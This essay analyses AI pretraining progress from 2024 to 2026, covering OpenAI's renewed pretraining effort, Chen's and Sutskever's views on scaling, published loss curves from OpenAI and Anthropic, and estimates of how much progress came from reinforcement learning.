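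Neglect of pretraining can't explain the whole period since GPT-4, because GPT-4.5 took most of the company's effort, according to its team. If that model's pretraining run ended in September 2024 and the renewed push began around May 2025, the neglect lasted about eight months. That could still do damage, because a large run can take two years to prepare.

The two explanations also fit together. OpenAI's existing pretraining recipe had become poor value, so it was reasonable to put people and chips into RL, which left fewer people looking for a better recipe. Google apparently kept looking. If so, the limit applied to a particular method at 2025 prices, not to pretraining in general.

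Later events favour this reading. If pretraining had been exhausted, half a year of extra work should have achieved little. Chen said the work had put OpenAI level with Google, although he was not a neutral judge. SemiAnalysis, which had been very critical in November, later changed its view. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) repeated the firm's July 2026 judgment that OpenAI "has overcome their pre-training issues". The firm gave no source for this either, but its analysts had no obvious wish to flatter OpenAI. The next model OpenAI released from a new pretraining run was GPT-5.5, in 2026.

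Kan and colleagues also thought that Gemini had fallen well behind OpenAI and Anthropic by then. They blamed the departure of many of Google's RL researchers and its decision to sell large amounts of compute to competitors. Their tone is combative and their forecasts for Google were bleak, but their explanation fits Chen's position fairly well, because it describes a lab whose lead in pretraining did not last once it was short of RL expertise and chips.

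### Sutskever's return to research

Sutskever, who by then ran his own company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), made a different case that November. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies loved scaling, he said, because it was a low-risk way to invest. They could put more data and compute into a known recipe and be confident of a better model, whereas research might produce nothing.

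He thought this period was ending because data is finite and the scale is already enormous. He said that increasing the scale a hundredfold would certainly make a difference, but he did not believe it would transform everything. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, for example, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only about 21%.

Sutskever's deeper objection was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first student, partly because labs design RL tasks with the benchmarks in mind. That would explain why a model can excel in a programming contest but introduce a new bug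 when asked to fix one.

Chen and the researchers in The Information's report would put more faith in pretraining here. Dwarkesh Patel raised the good objection that pretraining may be another form of the 10,000 hours. On this view, a model seems to generalise because its training text already contained something similar. Sutskever said only that it is very hard to tell how a model relies on its pretraining data.

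Sutskever and Chen agreed more about the need for new methods than their slogans suggest. Sutskever listed a different recipe for pretraining among the ways forward, and said that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining, though he based this on Twitter posts. Chen told Core Memory that finding the next paradigm matters much more than an update that puts OpenAI ahead for a few weeks. After some listeners took Sutskever's interview as a prediction that progress would stall, he clarified that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

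Chen and Sutskever disagreed about how much compute it takes to find new methods. Chen thought researchers couldn't be productive without more compute than their rivals. Sutskever said there were now "more companies than ideas". He noted that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, needed only two chips. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips, which he estimated would be equivalent to about two of today's. He added that o1's reasoning had not required especially large amounts of compute either.

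He also argued that SSI, which had raised $3 billion, was less far behind in compute than it looked, because larger companies use so much of theirs to serve customers. That argument is weak against OpenAI, at least for 2024, when inference took only about a quarter of its compute spending. Patel pointed out that OpenAI spent more on experiments each year than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that OpenAI has to divide its compute among many more projects and products.

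A rough calculation partly supports him. If OpenAI had split the $4.5 billion evenly among 300 projects, each would have had $15 million, enough to rent more than 800 H100s all year at $2 an hour each. That is hundreds of times what Sutskever says the transformer experiments needed. OpenAI does not split the money evenly, but a typical project there probably has enough chips to show that an idea works on a small scale.

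Chen's case is stronger for the next step, testing ideas at larger scale. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Many changes to pretraining help a small model but not a large one, and a lab can find out which ones only by training larger models. Chen has enough compute to do that for only a few of the 300 projects in the spreadsheet.

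## Chen's defence of scaling laws and the evidence of 2026

OpenAI's renewed effort on pretraining had its first public test in April 2026, when the company released GPT-5.5, codenamed Spud, from a new pretraining run. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. That means some of the credit belongs to work done before the half-year push Chen had described to Core Memory. Much of the research was probably older than the new team, since two years before Spud was early 2024, before the main run for GPT-4.5 had begun.

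GPT-5.5 shows that OpenAI could again take a new base model to release, but it is weaker evidence that the base model was much better than earlier ones. OpenAI later published loss scores for its base models, and Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.5's score was similar to that of GPT-4.5, which was 14 months older. This result is disappointing if the two models are the same size, but good if GPT-5.5 is much smaller, because GPT-4.5's main problem was its price. OpenAI's chart doesn't give the models' sizes.

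### Ten orders of magnitude

Chen made his most general case for pretraining in an interview with Latent Space on 25 June 2026. Asked about popular opinions he disagreed with, such as "pre-training is dead", he said he firmly believed in scaling laws. He argued that people had announced limits many times in the history of language models, and that better engineering or a new research insight had overcome them each time. He said scaling had held for "almost 10 orders of magnitude" and he saw no reason for it to stop.

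Chen cites a range of ten orders of magnitude, a factor of ten billion, and a regularity that holds over such a range deserves some trust. Anyone who had predicted that scaling would stop working at a randomly chosen point along the way would probably have been wrong. But over most of that range, the next step was so cheap that nobody had to ask whether it was affordable. If a run like GPT-4.5's cost about $430 million, then at the same prices a run with a ten-billionth of the compute would cost four cents, and one with ten times the compute would cost $4.3 billion.

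His argument is also hard to disprove, because any limit researchers have overcome counts in its favour, and any they haven't can always be called a problem they are still working on. Fair evidence against it would be a lab spending several years and a great deal of compute on pretraining without lowering its loss.

If every limit required a new technique to get past it, no single curve has held for ten orders of magnitude. The looser kind of scaling, the trend across successive models, has lasted. Chen's description of OpenAI fits this. The company has one group for pretraining, one for RL, and one for alignment and post-training. Each group scales up its main method and also looks for bets that would bring "different scaling properties or more aggressive scaling properties". In terms of the power law, those bets are attempts to lower a or raise b. Three to five bets from each group go into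 the main research plan and get large blocks of compute, and managers have smaller pools of compute to give to ideas they believe in.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the effect of such improvements in publicly known methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a published collection of text, then trained small models using combinations of the two. They scored the models on fairly easy benchmarks, because losses aren't comparable between models trained on different data. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as compute-efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times.

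Those figures support Chen's emphasis on "careful data engineering", but they come from tiny training runs, and Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models. They also think measures of efficiency understate the contribution of model research, much of which has gone into letting labs use more compute by keeping large runs from becoming unstable, running out of memory or taking far too long. This is close to Chen's account of breaking through one bottleneck after another. But if data has been the main source of efficiency gains, a shortage of it would hurt progress, and Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic text can make up for one.

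Chen also described an "evals crisis". The best-known benchmarks no longer distinguish between strong models, and a lab can raise its score by overtraining on problems that resemble the test. Loss on private text that no model has trained on is harder to inflate this way, and OpenAI published a measurement of this kind five months later.

### OpenAI's loss record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that AI developers use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. The company had tested its base models on a fixed sample of its internal code, which it had kept out of their training data.

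Pachocki gave the loss as log-perplexity. The table also converts it to perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

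The differences look small for models so far apart in ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on this scale. Chen had told Arm much the same in 2025.

The timing of the improvement is more surprising than its size. The evaluation group METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results for models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model, so the steeper line doesn't depend on it.

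The slow period was even flatter than METR's average suggests, since GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone accounts for a fall of 0.08. Mowshowitz saw little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. People who thought in 2024 and 2025 that OpenAI's pretraining had slowed were therefore right about most of the models they were using. If they made a mistake, it was to assume that the method was exhausted. Raschka took the chart as confirming what he had said all through 2025, that pretraining was not plateauing. The chart is good evidence that it wasn't plateauing in 2026, but its support for that view in 2025 comes mainly from GPT-4.5.

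GPT-4.5 matters most for judging Chen's claim of February 2025. Mowshowitz treats it as the exception to a period in which OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. So Chen was right that a much larger pretraining run still produced a better base model. The chart can't confirm that OpenAI was getting "the same returns", because that depends on how much compute the company used and how quickly loss on this code should fall as compute grows.

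GPT-4.5 also makes the acceleration look less abrupt. After it, OpenAI went back to base models with higher loss, which were presumably cheaper to run. The first part of the steep fall in 2026, up to GPT-5.5, therefore only brought loss back to roughly the level GPT-4.5 had reached a year earlier. The new lows came with later models, up to GPT-6.2 and the internal model beyond it.

### A breakthrough or a backlog

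gw thinks METR should have given more weight to an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems, applied two years of accumulated research in one go and used chips that had become available in the meantime. The bend in METR's graph comes at about the time of Spud. By gw's estimate, GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which leaves room for another large run, since outsiders usually put those at three or four months.

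A rough calculation supports gw. If the exponent of 0.05 that OpenAI measured in 2020 also applies to this code, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times the effective compute (compute multiplied by any gain in efficiency). Over about three and a half years, that is a factor of 2.8 a year. The total is not extraordinary, since Chen had described GPT-4.5 alone as a tenfold step, but it is unusual that OpenAI achieved so much of it within a few months.

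This explanation fits Chen's position quite well, because it means that pretraining improved when OpenAI put people, chips and better methods into it. It gives less reason to expect the 2026 rate to continue, since a lab can clear a two-year backlog only once.

### What the record can't settle

Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. OpenAI plotted loss against time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs and how much from better recipes. The fall is enough to support Chen's looser claim about scaling. To test the stricter claim, that one recipe keeps following its own curve, a researcher would need compute figures for several models trained the same way.

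The new tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o, which changed how its models divide up text, may also distort the comparison. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for it. If it splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 per token rather than 0.91, because the same total loss is spread over fewer tokens. Progress between GPT-4 and the models that followed might then be better than it looks. The concern does not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

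Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was an artefact of the measurement. He also pointed out that labs now train on more code, which would lower the loss on a test made of code without making the models better at everything else. Mowshowitz doubted that the shape was an artefact but noted that OpenAI says the test sample is small.

OpenAI is no longer the only company with a published loss curve. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, released Anthropic's curve on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that this curve also falls over time, so progress in pretraining is unlikely to be unique to OpenAI. The levels of the two curves are hard to compare, though, because loss depends on the tokenizer and the test text as well as on the model.

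### How much came from later training

Pretraining loss measures only the base model, so it doesn't capture what RL adds. Lorica (2026) gives an example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that frontier models gain 16.6 points a year, so the 22-point gap, much of which came from RL, equals about 16 months of progress.

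Other evidence also suggests that reasoning models had a large effect. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time they arrived, when OpenAI's base models were hardly improving. But one of its four measures, based on unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent RL training has not focused on that kind of work. If so, the benefits of RL depend a good deal on which tasks labs choose to train models on, as Chen's remark about hard-to-grade subjects suggests.

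The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, adds that the 2024 speed-up was confined to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's rate of progress also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025. On this reading, each company's progress sped up once, when it began using RL for reasoning on a large scale, and stayed faster. The pattern is plausible but rests on sparse data from two companies.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to put a number on progress from outside pretraining. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured how well their base models predicted text that had appeared after their training data ended. He then fitted a formula of this kind:

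ECI score = constant + p × (base model's log-perplexity) + q × (release date)

The coefficient q estimates how much models improve each year when their base models are equally good at prediction. Ivanov found 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models had improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so this is 52% of the total, with an interval of 35% to 75%. Roughly half of the progress would therefore have happened without any improvement in the base models' loss, and better base models account for most of the rest. This is fairly good evidence for Chen's view that labs need both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

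The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on web text instead of code. This weakens but does not remove Ord's objection to OpenAI's choice of test, because OpenAI may have changed its mix of training data in ways that the makers of open models did not.

The 52% may not apply to closed models, and Ivanov is unsure whether it does. The leading closed labs began large-scale RL earlier and may spend a different share of their compute on it. Developers of open models can also train on the output of stronger closed ones, which would raise their models' scores without lowering the base models' loss. In the formula, that gain would count as an effect of release date. Open developers also first adopted reasoning during the 18 months Ivanov studied, when easy gains were plentiful. Ord's estimate of how RL scales suggests that later gains will take much more compute.

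The formula also adds the two effects, whereas Chen says that they complement each other. If a better base model makes the same RL more productive, part of the benefit comes from combining the two, and the formula has no term to measure that part. But Ivanov's formula explains 90% of the variation in the models' scores, which leaves limited room for a strong interaction among these 19 models.

Pachocki had suggested that labs agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they can monitor their models well enough, so Kaplan discusses what a lab would do if it couldn't improve its base models. Lorica summarises Anthropic's concern that labs under such a limit would have a reason to get more out of RL and could use the time to find better training methods. Ivanov estimates that a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Pretraining and RL can therefore partly replace each other,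 even if a lab does best with both.

### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel's forecasts changed sharply over the same year. In a December 2025 essay, the podcaster complained that people were using the prestige of pretraining's scaling laws to justify optimism about RL, which had no comparable public trend. He cited Ord's millionfold estimate in support. He also thought labs would not need to train models on so many specific workplace skills if the models could learn on the job as people do.

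By 13 November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics.

Patel had set out specific reasons for doubt, so his reversal carries more weight than another prediction from a lab. But mathematics gives RL the clearest right and wrong answers to learn from, and success there does little to answer his worry about learning on the job. AI research is a mixed case. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could test many of the changes to training data that have driven pretraining so far, by training models on different data and comparing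 the results. Decisions about which idea deserves a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars are much harder to grade, because a lab can usually afford to try only one or two ideas at that scale.
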